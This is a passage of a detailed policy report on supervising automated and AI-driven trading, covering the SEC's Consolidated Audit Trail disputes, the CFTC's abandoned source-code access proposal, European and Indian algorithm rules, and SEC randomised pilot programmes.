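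The SEC approved a replacement model in March 2026. It keeps the equal thirds but bars exchanges from charging their members a fee that directly passes on the exchanges' own share. Exchanges might still recover the money indirectly by raising other fees. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* set out broker fees starting in May 2026. The exchanges and FINRA may not bill brokers under the model after March 2028.

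The same two challengers returned to the appeals court eight days after the SEC approved the new model. SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) and the *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supported them and their request to suspend the order.

### Privacy, security and the law

Other opponents object to the audit trail whatever it costs. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who defends people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing." Blue sheets began with a request about particular trades, whereas the CAT collects everyone's orders in case an investigator later needs them. Peirce objects to this blanket collection, but it also makes the CAT useful, because nobody knows beforehand which trading investigators will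 need to reconstruct.

The legal objection is that Congress never authorised such a database. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) makes this argument and calls the cost to investors an unlegislated tax. The SEC replies that two sections of the Securities Exchange Act give it the authority. One requires exchanges and brokers to keep and supply whatever records the SEC considers necessary or appropriate in the public interest. The appeals court declined to decide whether this wording is broad enough, because it had already found sufficient reason to reject the funding order.

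Security concerns centre on the harm hackers could do with investors' personal details. The American Securities Association's president called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The association renewed its warnings in July 2026 after a leak of SEC case files (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*).

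The SEC has largely conceded on privacy and security. In 2020 it let the exchanges and FINRA stop collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals. An order of January 2026 made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign individuals and to companies, and allowed the deletion of customer details already in the database.

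The customer code survived, so examiners can still see that one unnamed customer traded through five brokers. To learn the customer's name, they must ask a broker, usually through the electronic blue sheets. This delays an investigation, but removing the code would do more damage because examiners use it to find the pattern. The security benefit is also limited, because blue sheets still carry names, addresses and taxpayer numbers, and the July leak came from case files, where an investigator might keep such details whatever the CAT contains.

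### The position in late 2026

The SEC has also reduced what the system must do. In 2025, for example, it dropped a requirement to link customers' orders with the market-wide quotes and prices at the time. Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* describes further changes, proposed in December 2025, that could save $55 million to $73 million a year. The SEC approved them in March 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan Related to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The 2026 budget was about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

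In April 2026 the SEC went beyond cutting costs and asked the public whether it needed the audit trail at all, and which regulatory tasks depended on it. In Argyris's terms, this was the start of double-loop learning. It came 14 years after the SEC adopted the rule, after the industry had spent most of the money.

Hundreds of comments followed. In August the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, announced an overhaul. *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reported that it would include a review of whether the agency had the resources to take charge of the audit trail. The SEC's proposal, published on 20 November, would repeal Rule 613. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same information as now, but to the SEC or an organisation it chose. Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's budget.

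Many of the companies involved favour public funding. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe among its supporters. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the present structure for "insular decision making" and large cost overruns. The SEC would have more reason to control costs if they came out of its own budget, but it could lose the audit trail if a future Congress declined to fund it. Twelve members of Congress had already backed the challenge to the 2026 funding model. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the existing system remains in place until the SEC adopts a final rule.

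The proposal would also limit the record's precision by requiring most firms to keep their clocks only within 50 milliseconds of official time. One broker's clock could run 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, so an examiner could not tell from timestamps less than a tenth of a second apart which broker acted first. The daisy chain solves this for a single order, because Broker B cannot receive the order before Broker A sends it, but it does not help with two separate orders, such as a suspicious sale and the purchase it may have provoked.

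### What the trail shows about an AI agent's order

The events and codes that the SEC describes show what happened to an order and which customer it belonged to, but not whether a person, a conventional algorithm or an AI agent decided to place it. The system treats some manually handled orders differently from electronic ones, but a customer tapping a button in a brokerage app and an AI agent acting for that customer both send electronic orders. Unless the trail's detailed technical specifications include a marker for AI agents, an examiner cannot pick out the agents' orders.

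Suppose 3,000 customers of six brokers sell the same share within two seconds. The CAT is well suited to finding this pattern, whereas assembling the records would have taken weeks in 2010. But the order records could look the same whether the customers had set similar price limits in advance or their AI agents all ran on one model that misread a headline, and each explanation calls for a different response. The SEC also could not measure what share of trading comes from agents, which it would need to know to judge whether they make markets more or less stable.

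Examiners would have to ask brokers which orders came from agents. A broker that offers a dedicated connection for agents could identify the orders that came through it, but it might not recognise an agent that logs in to the ordinary app with the customer's password. A new CAT field would have the same weakness, because brokers can report only what they know. European and Indian regulators already require identifiers for some trading algorithms, but these identifiers work best when a firm knows which program it is running.

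Even a reliable marker would leave much of the order unexplained. To find out why an agent sold, an examiner would need the customer's instruction, the version of the model and the material the agent had read. The customer and the AI developer may have that information, but neither reports to the audit trail.

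## Rules that look inside the algorithm: the CFTC, Europe and India

Order records show what a program did in the market, but not how it works. Three regulators have tried to supervise the program itself. In 2015 the CFTC proposed opening trading firms' source code to its staff, but it abandoned the proposal in 2020. Since January 2018, European rules have required firms to test, document and label their algorithms. In 2025 India decided to register the algorithms that retail investors use, with stricter conditions for algorithms whose logic is secret.

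### The fight over source code

The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT would have placed risk controls at the trading firm, its broker and the futures exchange, whereas the SEC's Market Access Rule puts the main duty on the broker. WatersTechnology's *CFTC Publishes New Wide-Ranging Automated Trading Rule For Futures* lists the proposed requirements, which included limits on messages and order sizes and standards for developing, testing and monitoring trading systems. Firms that traded by algorithm over a direct connection to an exchange would also have had to register with the CFTC and join the National Futures Association, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*.

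The most disputed part concerned source code, the text of a program as its developers write it. Firms would have had to keep their code and every change to it in a repository open to the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena, according to two lawyers writing in Markets Media. Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) calls the code a trader's most valuable asset and most closely guarded secret. Anyone who obtained it could predict the firm's orders and trade ahead of them. A firm that receives a subpoena can ask a federal judge to block or narrow it, and the proposal would have removed that protection. The SEC's loss of case files in 2026 showed that the worry about leaks was reasonable.

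In November 2016 the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* reduced the plan's three levels of control to two. Requests for code would have needed approval from the commissioners themselves, but still no judge's approval. The industry remained dissatisfied. Over the two rounds the CFTC received 100 comment letters, and most of the objections it later summarised concerned registration, cost, overlapping controls and access to code.

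The commissioners withdrew the proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two. In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that the rule would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than half, and Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the proposed access to source code "likely unconstitutional". Quintenz also said that exchanges and firms already had good reason to control their systems. Knight's failure is strong evidence against relying on that incentive.

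Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, cited a surge in data traffic in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on dollar interest rates. Traffic reportedly rose tenfold in September and October 2019. The exchange responded by raising penalties for excessive messages and disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought a required limit on messages could have prevented the surge. The other dissenter, Dan Berkovitz, argued that trading firms should also have some of the controls because orders begin with them.

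Neither dissenter defended letting the CFTC read the code. Berkovitz conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far", and Behnam complained that the CFTC had discarded the rest too. The industry had also opposed registration and the layers of controls, so a version without the code provision might still have failed. But Tarbert singled out that provision as the most problematic, and it made the whole package much easier to attack.

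### Three principles for exchanges

The CFTC adopted three Risk Principles in December 2020 in place of Regulation AT. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. They must also apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its rules and controls are reasonably designed for these purposes.

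Tarbert defended the principles by arguing that exchanges understand their own systems better than the CFTC does and can update their controls without waiting for a new rule. Behnam noted that the proposed text was three sentences long, compared with more than six pages for Regulation AT, and that the CFTC itself thought exchanges might already comply. The Eurodollar surge supports both of them. The exchange adapted its rules quickly, as Tarbert would expect, and it did so before the principles existed. In a similar case today, the main difference would be that the exchange had to notify the CFTC. That would help the agency see a disruption, but to learn what the programs were doing, it would still need a firm's cooperation or a subpoena.

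### Testing, labels and self-assessment in Europe

Europe's main securities law, MiFID II, took effect on 3 January 2018. Its detailed requirements for trading firms are in a technical standard called RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the European Union. Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic when a computer automatically determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) interprets this broadly, so trading is algorithmic even when a program fills in the price and a trader only has to click to approve. The definition excludes trading where a program only suggests a share and a trader decides on and enters the order, as well as simple routers that only pick the venue.

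RTS 6 requires a firm to check that an algorithm works with the exchange's systems and to test its behaviour away from the live market. The firm must also test its systems at twice their peak message volume from the past six months, so a system that peaked at five million messages a day must show that it could handle ten million. The firm needs a kill switch, pre-trade limits and live monitoring by both the trader and an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Once a year, the firm assesses its own compliance and writes a validation report.

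European transaction reports also identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for the execution. The US audit trail could use such a label to distinguish algorithms from people. But the label only identifies the algorithm, so a supervisor has to check the firm's own records to learn what the algorithm does.

Labels are also hard to compare. Germany began requiring them in 2013, and Coombs (2016), who interviewed firms and regulators there, found "creative interpretation" of the requirement. Suppose two firms run the same strategy in 50 shares. One gives it a single label and the other uses 50, so a supervisor who counts labels will think the second firm has far more algorithms. In 2026, ESMA still reports that some firms lump many activities into one strategy while others claim thousands.

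### How well firms understand their own programs

*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* reports interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021, including 13 senior people at investment firms and three regulators. Most of the firms had made a serious effort to comply, though one senior manager said that very few people outside trading and development could explain even in basic terms what each algorithm did. Another had spent much of a career in algorithmic compliance but could not read code. A compliance officer said colleagues could only repeat what the programmer told them, which defeats the purpose of an independent check.

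Other interviewees described weaker efforts. One firm had hired consultants a month before the rules took effect and asked for the minimum. Another had slowed some algorithms to avoid the stricter requirements. This may have made the algorithms safer, but it was not the purpose of the rules. At some firms, the kill switch was a series of people who would intervene, and one manager saw no need for a switch because the firm did not trade with its own money.

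The interviewees came from the author's professional network, so their answers cannot show how common these weaknesses were. The answers are still useful because the interviewees were anonymous, and several admitted things that a firm would be unlikely to write in a self-assessment. None recalled an incident caused by a failure of pre-deployment checks. A former FCA official predicted that the regulator would return to the subject only after another flash crash. Less than a year later, a mistaken sale by Citigroup caused one in Nordic markets. ESMA and national regulators responded in 2024 with a joint review of pre-trade controls.

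The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered 10 firms that trade with their own money. The firms' self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review, and all 10 had adequate pre-trade controls. Most kept complete inventories of their algorithms, often with a description of what each was meant to do. Firms introduced algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely, and many fully reviewed an existing algorithm again before using it in another market.

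The weaknesses were similar to those in the interviews. Some compliance staff knew too little to challenge the traders, and some self-assessments skipped whole topics, including outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. Some firms tested their algorithms against too few kinds of market stress. Firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendors had developed the algorithms.

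The FCA based these findings on the firms' documents, a request for data and meetings. This is a good way to learn whether a firm has a testing procedure, but not whether the test would catch a dangerous program. The FCA later obtained attestations from two of the firms, which are formal assurances that a firm will make the required changes, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Knight's chief executive had also signed an assurance, so the value of these attestations depends on whether the FCA later checks the changes.

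ESMA's 2026 briefing is meant to make supervision more consistent, but it is not binding. It says that traders should not be able to override a hard block, and that firms should check the running total of the small orders an algorithm splits from a large one, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. Such a loop caused Knight's losses in 2012. The briefing also says that firms should consider new tests when they make changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change.

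ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. It reasons that algorithms should be explainable because compliance staff must understand them in general terms. That modest training requirement is weak support for expecting algorithms to be explainable. A compliance officer who cannot check a programmer's account of ordinary code will find it even harder to check an account of a trained model.

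### India's white boxes and black boxes

India's framework is aimed at retail investors. The country's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set it out in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). Brokers are responsible for securing connections and handling customers' complaints, while exchanges supervise algorithm testing and approve the companies that supply the algorithms. The exchange gives each registered algorithm an identifier that is attached to its orders. Customers who write their own programs must register them only if the programs send more than a set number of orders per second.

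The framework distinguishes white-box algorithms, whose logic is disclosed and can be replicated, from black-box algorithms, whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst, according to ABCAUS, an Indian website on tax and company law. The provider must also keep a research report on each black-box algorithm and register the algorithm again if its logic changes.

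This distinction is useful to customers because it shows whether they can judge a strategy themselves or must trust its seller. But it is a poor measure of danger to the market. If thousands of customers used the same fully disclosed rule to sell after a 5 percent fall, together they could deepen the fall much as portfolio insurers did in 1987, while a secret algorithm that trades ten shares a week could not.

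An AI agent does not fit the framework neatly. The definition of automated trading from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) refers to orders generated when "certain specified parameters" are met, but a customer who tells an agent to buy a share when it looks cheap has specified no parameter. The customer knows the instruction but cannot replicate the agent's decision, which suggests that the agent is a black box. It is unclear, however, whether its provider is the AI developer, the company that connected the model to the market, or the customer. An agent that sends three orders a day would stay below any threshold set in orders per second.

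Brokers and vendors needed more time even for conventional programs. At their request, SEBI postponed the start date from 1 August 2025 to October, and a further extension delayed full application until April 2026 (SEBI, 2025).

### Does more detail mean more insight?

The legal scholar Alessio Azzutti argues that Europe already has a better model in its AI Act, a general law whose strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Trading is not on the high-risk list, so those duties do not cover it. Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, compared the two laws on five duties:

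| Duty | High-risk systems under the AI Act | Algorithms under MiFID II and RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A documented process throughout the system's life | Controls before, during and after trading |
| Data | Training data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Almost nothing specific |
| Technical documents | A prescribed list, including design, purpose and performance | Details of strategies and controls if the supervisor asks |
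| Transparency | The provider must help users interpret the system's output | Compliance staff must understand the algorithms in general terms |
| Human oversight | People must be able to interpret the system, resist over-trusting it and stop it | Monitoring and a kill switch |

Azzutti concludes that the AI Act's duties are more detailed than those in European trading rules, which is right as a reading of the two texts. Azzutti argues that under the trading rules, supervisors judge a program mainly by its visible conduct, usually after the fact, and that the same requirements apply to simple rule-based programs and self-learning systems. Supervisors rarely test algorithms themselves and depend on firms' self-assessments. Azzutti proposes that regulators grade each system by its methods, what it can do in the market and the damage it could cause, and set stricter duties for the riskier ones.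 Classifying all AI trading as high-risk would, in Azzutti's view, raise costs and spread supervisors too thinly.

The proposal would help most where a firm buys its algorithm from someone else. RTS 6 makes the trading firm responsible but requires it to get the necessary information from the seller by contract, and the FCA found that some firms had not obtained enough. The AI Act instead makes the company that built a system responsible for explaining it.

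For the other duties, the benefit of detail is less clear. Azzutti concedes that finance has no agreed measures of data quality. A firm could document five years of clean, complete prices that include no example of the kind of crash that would make its model fail. Supervisors would receive longer documents, but the companies they supervise would still write them. The AI Act also lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, the same weakness that Azzutti finds in MiFID II.

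A supervisor can learn more from a short rule if it leads to a demonstration. For example, an inspector can ask a firm to use its kill switch in a test system and time how long it takes to cancel the orders. The firm cannot improve that time by drafting better documents. When ESMA consulted the industry, many practitioners doubted that the annual self-assessments were of much use to supervisors, but most opposed a standard template because they feared it would encourage box-ticking. Requiring more documents carries the same risk unless someone runs the system and checks its behaviour against them.

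### From source code to weights and prompts

Three failures described earlier show what a supervisor might have learned by reading code. A supervisor who read the algorithm the mutual fund used in the 2010 Flash Crash could have found its volume target in a few lines and seen that rising volume would speed up the sales. The supervisor could not have learned from the code how few buyers there would be that afternoon.

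Navinder Sarao's program is the best argument for giving regulators access to source code. Officials who read it would have found an instruction to keep moving large orders away from the market price so that they wouldn't be filled, which would have exposed the spoofing. But investigators can subpoena code once they suspect someone, and they took years to suspect Sarao. A repository would have helped only if officials had searched thousands of programs without a suspect in mind.

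A code repository might have misled an inspector at Knight, because the trouble came from old code left on one server and the inspector would have been reading the approved version. At most, a careful reader might have questioned the reused flag.

A supervisor learns even less from the source code of a program built around a trained model. That code may only collect prices and news, pass them to the model and send whatever order comes back. The same code could run a cautious model or a reckless one. The behaviour comes from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and a supervisor cannot read a trading rule from them as they could from a line of code.

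An agent based on a language model also has a prompt, which contains its written instructions. This makes supervision easier in one respect, because a compliance officer who cannot read code can read a prompt. The officer can also read the list of tools to see whether the agent may place orders or only suggest them. But the prompt does not fully determine what the agent will do, because the same prompt can produce a different trade after the developer updates the model or when the agent reads a different web page.

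Testing can fill part of the gap, but it takes many runs. If an agent misreads an instruction at random once in every 1,000 attempts, a firm that tests it 100 times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the error. A 95 percent chance takes about 3,000 runs. The results apply only to the model version and situations tested, so a firm that does not know the model has been updated will not know to test again.

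If the CFTC's 2015 proposal were in force today, a trading firm's repository might contain the prompt and the code connecting a model to the market. The model's weights would usually belong to an AI developer that does not trade futures and so would have no duty to keep a repository. European rules cover the model indirectly, by requiring the trading firm to understand and control any algorithm it uses. A small broker has little power to make a large AI developer explain a model or announce every change to it. But ESMA also expects the firm to be able to suspend an outside algorithm without the supplier's consent, which even a small broker can do if it controls the connection to the exchange.

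## When the SEC ran controlled trials

In the cases so far, regulators were better at adopting remedies than at finding out whether they worked. They usually changed a rule for all stocks at about the same time, which left little to compare the results with. Three times since 2004, the SEC instead planned an experiment, changing a rule for some stocks but not others. It used the results of the first trial to repeal a 69-year-old restriction, and it let the second trial expire after two years. A federal court stopped the third before any fees had changed.

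### What a comparison group adds

An investigator can reconstruct a crash order by order without learning what would have happened under a different rule. Comparing the market before and after a new rule doesn't settle the question either, because other things also change, as the counts of cancelled trades under the price bands showed.

Random assignment deals with this problem. If a regulator picks 1,000 of 3,000 stocks by lottery and changes a rule only for those, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. An interest-rate rise or a political shock affects both. If the groups then diverge by more than chance would explain, the rule is the likely cause. People can draw that conclusion without first agreeing on a theory of how markets work.

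### Short sales without the price test

Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less, had to follow the SEC's "tick test" on the exchanges from 1938. If a share had just fallen from $20.01 to $20.00, a short seller had to ask for at least $20.01. The rule was meant to stop short sellers from driving a price down with repeated sales.

The SEC adopted the test after studying 20 securities over two short periods in 1937. Its special study concluded in 1963 that the test did not achieve its objectives. In 1976 the SEC proposed suspending it for some or all stocks, but the New York Stock Exchange and others objected, and the SEC dropped the idea in 1980.

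In July 2004 the SEC adopted Regulation SHO, which allowed it to run a trial. The agency ranked the stocks in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small US companies, by trading volume within each market. It then exempted every third stock from the tick test and from a similar test on Nasdaq. Whether a stock ranks fifth or sixth by volume should have little to do with how short sellers treat it, so this selection should work almost like a random one. The trial began on 2 May 2005.

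The SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions Under the Regulation SHO* (2007), a study by its staff economists, compares the two groups over the first six months. For stocks listed on the New York and American exchanges, short sales made up the following share of trading volume:

| | Four months before | First six months | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks freed from the test | 24.41% | 26.32% | +1.91 |
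| Other stocks | 24.27% | 24.16% | −0.11 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, about two percentage points, so the tick test had been limiting some short selling. Removing it also reduced the number of shares on offer at the best displayed prices, but had no clear effect on what investors paid to trade. Prices swung somewhat more within the day, mainly in smaller stocks.

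The economists also looked for "bear raids", in which short sellers push a price below its proper value. A raid should cause a sharp fall followed by a quick recovery. The freed stocks did have more sharp moves that reversed within five minutes, but upward spikes increased as much as downward ones. This evidence is indirect, since we can't infer traders' intentions from price patterns, but it counts against the main argument for the test.

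At a roundtable on the trial, nine of the 12 outside experts explicitly supported removing the restrictions, and the other three gave no direct opinion, according to a 2006 speech published by the SEC. The SEC repealed the restrictions for all stocks, effective 6 July 2007.

### The crisis that came after the trial

Fourteen months later Lehman Brothers failed, and the SEC temporarily banned short selling in financial companies' shares. Regulators learn little from such bans because, as *Are Short Selling Restrictions Effective* (2023) points out, officials impose them in response to events that may themselves move prices.

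The repeal of the tick test became controversial, and in early 2010 the SEC brought back a limited restriction, which National Law Review's *Trading Halts and Other Trading Restrictions COVID 19 Environment* calls the "alternative uptick rule". It applies only after a stock has fallen 10 percent from the previous day's close. For the rest of that day and the next, short sellers must ask for more than the best price any buyer is offering. This rule made it harder for dealers to hedge exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015.

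The SEC's 2010 rule is consistent with the evidence from its trial, which did not cover a crisis. The economists' data ran from May to October 2005, when the stocks they studied generally rose. Those data gave good grounds for removing the test in ordinary markets, where the 2010 rule still does not apply, but they could not show whether a restriction helps when investors are panicking.

When the SEC repealed the test for every stock, it also removed the comparison group. If it had left even 300 randomly chosen stocks under the old test, researchers could have compared them with the rest in the autumn of 2008. The agency also introduced the 2010 rule without a comparable trial, although individual stocks fall by 10 percent often enough for a trial to be practical.

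### A wider tick for small companies

The tick size is the smallest step between quoted prices. For US shares it was an eighth of a dollar until 1997, then a sixteenth, and it has been one cent since 2001. Initial public offerings fell from 849 in 1996 to 87 in 2003, and some people in the industry blamed the smaller tick size. They argued that it narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, so dealers earned too little to support trading and research in small stocks.

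In 2012 Congress asked the SEC to study the question, and SEC staff concluded that the one-cent tick was one of many possible causes. At a roundtable the next year, many panellists thought other causes mattered more, but there was broad support for a trial, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plans Order Approving the National Market System Plan to Implement* (2015). In February 2014 the House of Representatives voted 412 to 4 for a bill to widen the tick. The Senate did not pass it, but in June the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to design a trial.

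The exchanges and FINRA sorted 2,399 smaller stocks by company size, share price and trading volume, according to the official evaluation, Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018). They then drew stocks at random from each category, so that no group would be filled by chance with unusually small companies. The new rules applied from October 2016.

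| Group | Stocks | Steps for quotes | Rules for trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,199 | One cent | No change |
| Test group 1 | 400 | Five cents | No change |
| Test group 2 | 400 | Five cents | Five-cent steps, with exceptions |
| Test group 3 | 400 | Five cents | As in group 2; in most cases a venue also could not match the best displayed price unless it was displaying that price itself |

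Economic theory predicted a mixed result. *U.S. Tick Size Pilot* (2018) reviews a model in which a larger tick leads more traders to post orders and wait, which makes more shares available at the best price but widens the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose that with a one-cent tick, sellers offer 300 shares at $10.03 and another 300 at each cent above that. With a five-cent tick, they might offer 2,000 shares at $10.05. A buyer of 100 shares then pays two cents more per share, but a buyer of 2,000 pays nearly a cent less per share on average.

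Blau and Whitby report in *Rethinking Decimalization* that several studies of the earlier tick reductions found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, which fits the prediction that a larger tick would widen it. Markets Media's *Trade Informatics Analysis Supports SEC Tick Size Pilot Program* reports that, during the trial, costs for a group of asset managers rose slightly in test group 1 and fell in groups 2 and 3. Their costs also fell in the control group, however, so the wider tick cannot account for the whole saving.

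Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2018) concluded that trading had become more expensive for investors in all three test groups. Citadel is a trading firm with a stake in the rules, but the Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2019), signed by several dozen senior academics, also says that investors' costs rose substantially. The companies did not gain the additional analyst coverage that supporters had hoped for. According to Lofchie's *SEC Finds That Tick Size Has No Effect on Stock Prices*, SEC staff found that the wider tick did not raise the companies' share prices either. The SEC let the wider tick lapse on schedule in autumn 2018.

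The finding on analysts is weaker than the finding on costs. A dealer's costs change on the first day of a new tick size, but a bank is unlikely to hire analysts because of a rule that may end in two years.

The Roundtable's members also doubted the SEC had needed the trial. A five-cent tick on a $50 share is economically similar to a one-cent tick on a $10 share, so researchers could have compared existing stocks at little cost, or used data from the tick changes of 1997 and 2001. This is a fair criticism of the trial as research. But supporters of the wider tick already had access to that evidence, and 412 members of the House had voted for the change anyway. The SEC avoided a much larger mistake by limiting the change to 1,200 stocks for two years.

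### The trial a court stopped

On most US exchanges, a broker whose order waits to be filled receives a small rebate, and the broker who trades against it pays a fee. Since 2005 the SEC has capped the fee at 30 cents per 100 shares. Brokers usually keep the rebates, so they have a reason to send customers' orders to the exchange that pays the most, even if another would fill them on better terms. Defenders say rebates benefit everyone by encouraging brokers to post better prices.

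In July 2016 an SEC advisory committee voted 15 to 1 for an experiment to settle the argument. In December 2018 the SEC adopted the Transaction Fee Pilot. The SEC planned to randomly assign 1,460 stocks to two equal groups, cutting the maximum fee to 10 cents per 100 shares in one and banning rebates in the other. Other stocks would be the control group. The trial would last a year, or two if the SEC extended it.

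Several exchanges sued, and on 16 June 2020 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the trial down in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Judge Harry Edwards wrote that "Rules are not adopted in search of regulatory problems to solve." The court held that the SEC may not use its general rulemaking power to impose significant, costly and unequal requirements merely to collect data that might show whether a problem deserves regulation.

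The SEC had described the arguments about rebates at length but had not said which side it believed or what it would do with the results. It had also exempted trading venues that competed with the exchanges and handled about a third of volume. The judges did not need to decide whether the SEC's economic analysis was adequate.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not forbid experiments. Edwards wrote that the SEC's right to run "experimental initiatives" was not the issue, and distinguished the tick-size trial as one Congress had commanded. In a separate opinion, Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed with the result but called the case closer than it looked, and pointed out that Congress had ordered only a study of tick sizes. The SEC had run that trial on its own authority. Pillard wrote that, for a trial to be lawful, the agency must identify a suspected problem within its remit, a way to test it, and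 the kinds of steps it might take if the data supported them.

An agency can meet Pillard's conditions without prejudging the answer, just as a scientist states a hypothesis before testing it. A few more paragraphs in the SEC's rule might have saved the trial. But in practice the ruling made experiments look riskier than permanent rules. When the SEC tried again in 2022, it proposed concrete changes to tick sizes and fee caps "instead of a pilot study", as the D.C. Circuit (2025) put it in a later case. In 2024 it adopted a version of those changes, which lowered fee caps for the whole market even though the planned trial of lower fees on 730 stocks had never run.

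Spitzer and Talley (2014) had anticipated this kind of conflict in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*. They used a mathematical model of an agency and a court, and concluded that regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment and judges too resistant.

A firm's view of a trial can depend on what the trial would replace. Citadel Securities supported the exchanges' case against the fee trial, but in *Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (April 2026) it asked the SEC to replace the 2024 rule with a two-year randomised trial. The trial would cut the tick to half a cent for 30 stocks and compare them with 30 others. Citadel's main complaint is that the rule would harm stocks that are harder to trade, but all 60 stocks would be among the easiest to trade, so the trial could not test that complaint. It would, however, delay the rule, and the Roundtable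 had warned in 2019 that interested parties can use trials to delay.

### What a trial can miss

A short trial will probably not include a rare disaster. If a severe crash comes about once every ten years, a two-year trial has roughly one chance in five of including one. Even if it does, a thousand stocks that fall together in one panic are not a thousand separate tests. A market-wide circuit breaker is even harder to test this way, because it stops every stock at once and leaves no comparison group.

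Changing a rule for some stocks can also affect the others. *Potential pilot problems* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2019) studied how often short sellers on the New York Stock Exchange accepted a buyer's price at once instead of waiting for a better one. When the 2005 trial began, they did so more often in the stocks freed from the rule and less often in the others, probably because they had switched to the freed stocks.

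Suppose 20 percent of short sales are aggressive in both groups before the trial. The share then rises to 26 percent in the freed third of stocks and falls to 18 percent in the rest. The usual comparison gives an effect of eight points. But if every stock has the same amount of short selling, the share across the whole market rises by less than one point.

The full repeal in 2007 had a different effect. Short sellers became more aggressive even in stocks that had been free of the test since 2005. One possible reason is that they could now sell a whole index's worth of shares at once, without the test holding up two-thirds of the orders. Boehmer and colleagues had to measure these side effects by comparing the control stocks before and after each change, so other events may have contributed. Their results still show that an accurate comparison between two groups can poorly predict what happens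 when the rule changes for everyone.

People may also behave differently because they know about the trial. In medicine, researchers can hide from patients and doctors who is getting the drug, but the SEC has to publish the list of stocks. Its economists warned in 2007 that would-be manipulators might have been "on good behavior" during the short-selling trial because they feared closer scrutiny. Firms that profit from an existing rule, by contrast, have an incentive to make the alternative look bad. *The role of pilot studies in financial regulation* (Harris, Kahn and colleagues, 2026), written by four of the Roundtable's signatories, lists the inability to run blind trials among the method's main limits, along with cost, selection bias and spillovers.

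Finally, regulators often start where they expect the least harm, as a developer might when releasing an AI system in stages. When they began publishing corporate bond prices in the early 2000s, they started mostly with large issues from financially strong companies. Researchers found that customers' trading costs fell, but the early results came from the bonds that regulators had the least reason to worry about. By February 2005, publication covered all eligible bonds.

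## Algorithms that learn, and offences that require intent

When the SEC's economists looked for bear raids in the 2005 trial, they could not tell from prices what the short sellers had intended. Courts often have to settle that question, because many market-abuse offences require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. If a trader used a program with fixed instructions, prosecutors can look for the intent in its design. But some newer programs find their own strategies by trial and error and may arrive at a harmful tactic that nobody planned.

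### Proving intent from a program's design

Spoofers profit by placing orders they mean to cancel. Suppose a futures contract trades at $100. A spoofer places a genuine order to buy ten contracts at $99.98 and false orders to sell 500 just above $100. Other traders see a heavy supply and lower their prices, and one of them sells to the spoofer at $99.98. The spoofer cancels the false orders, then does the same thing in reverse to sell the ten contracts at $100.02. The gain is tiny, but a program can repeat the cycle thousands of times.

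Congress banned spoofing in US futures markets in 2010. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) discusses the provision, which covers bids and offers made "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Share trading has no separate spoofing law, according to Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm*, so regulators rely on general rules against fraud and manipulation.

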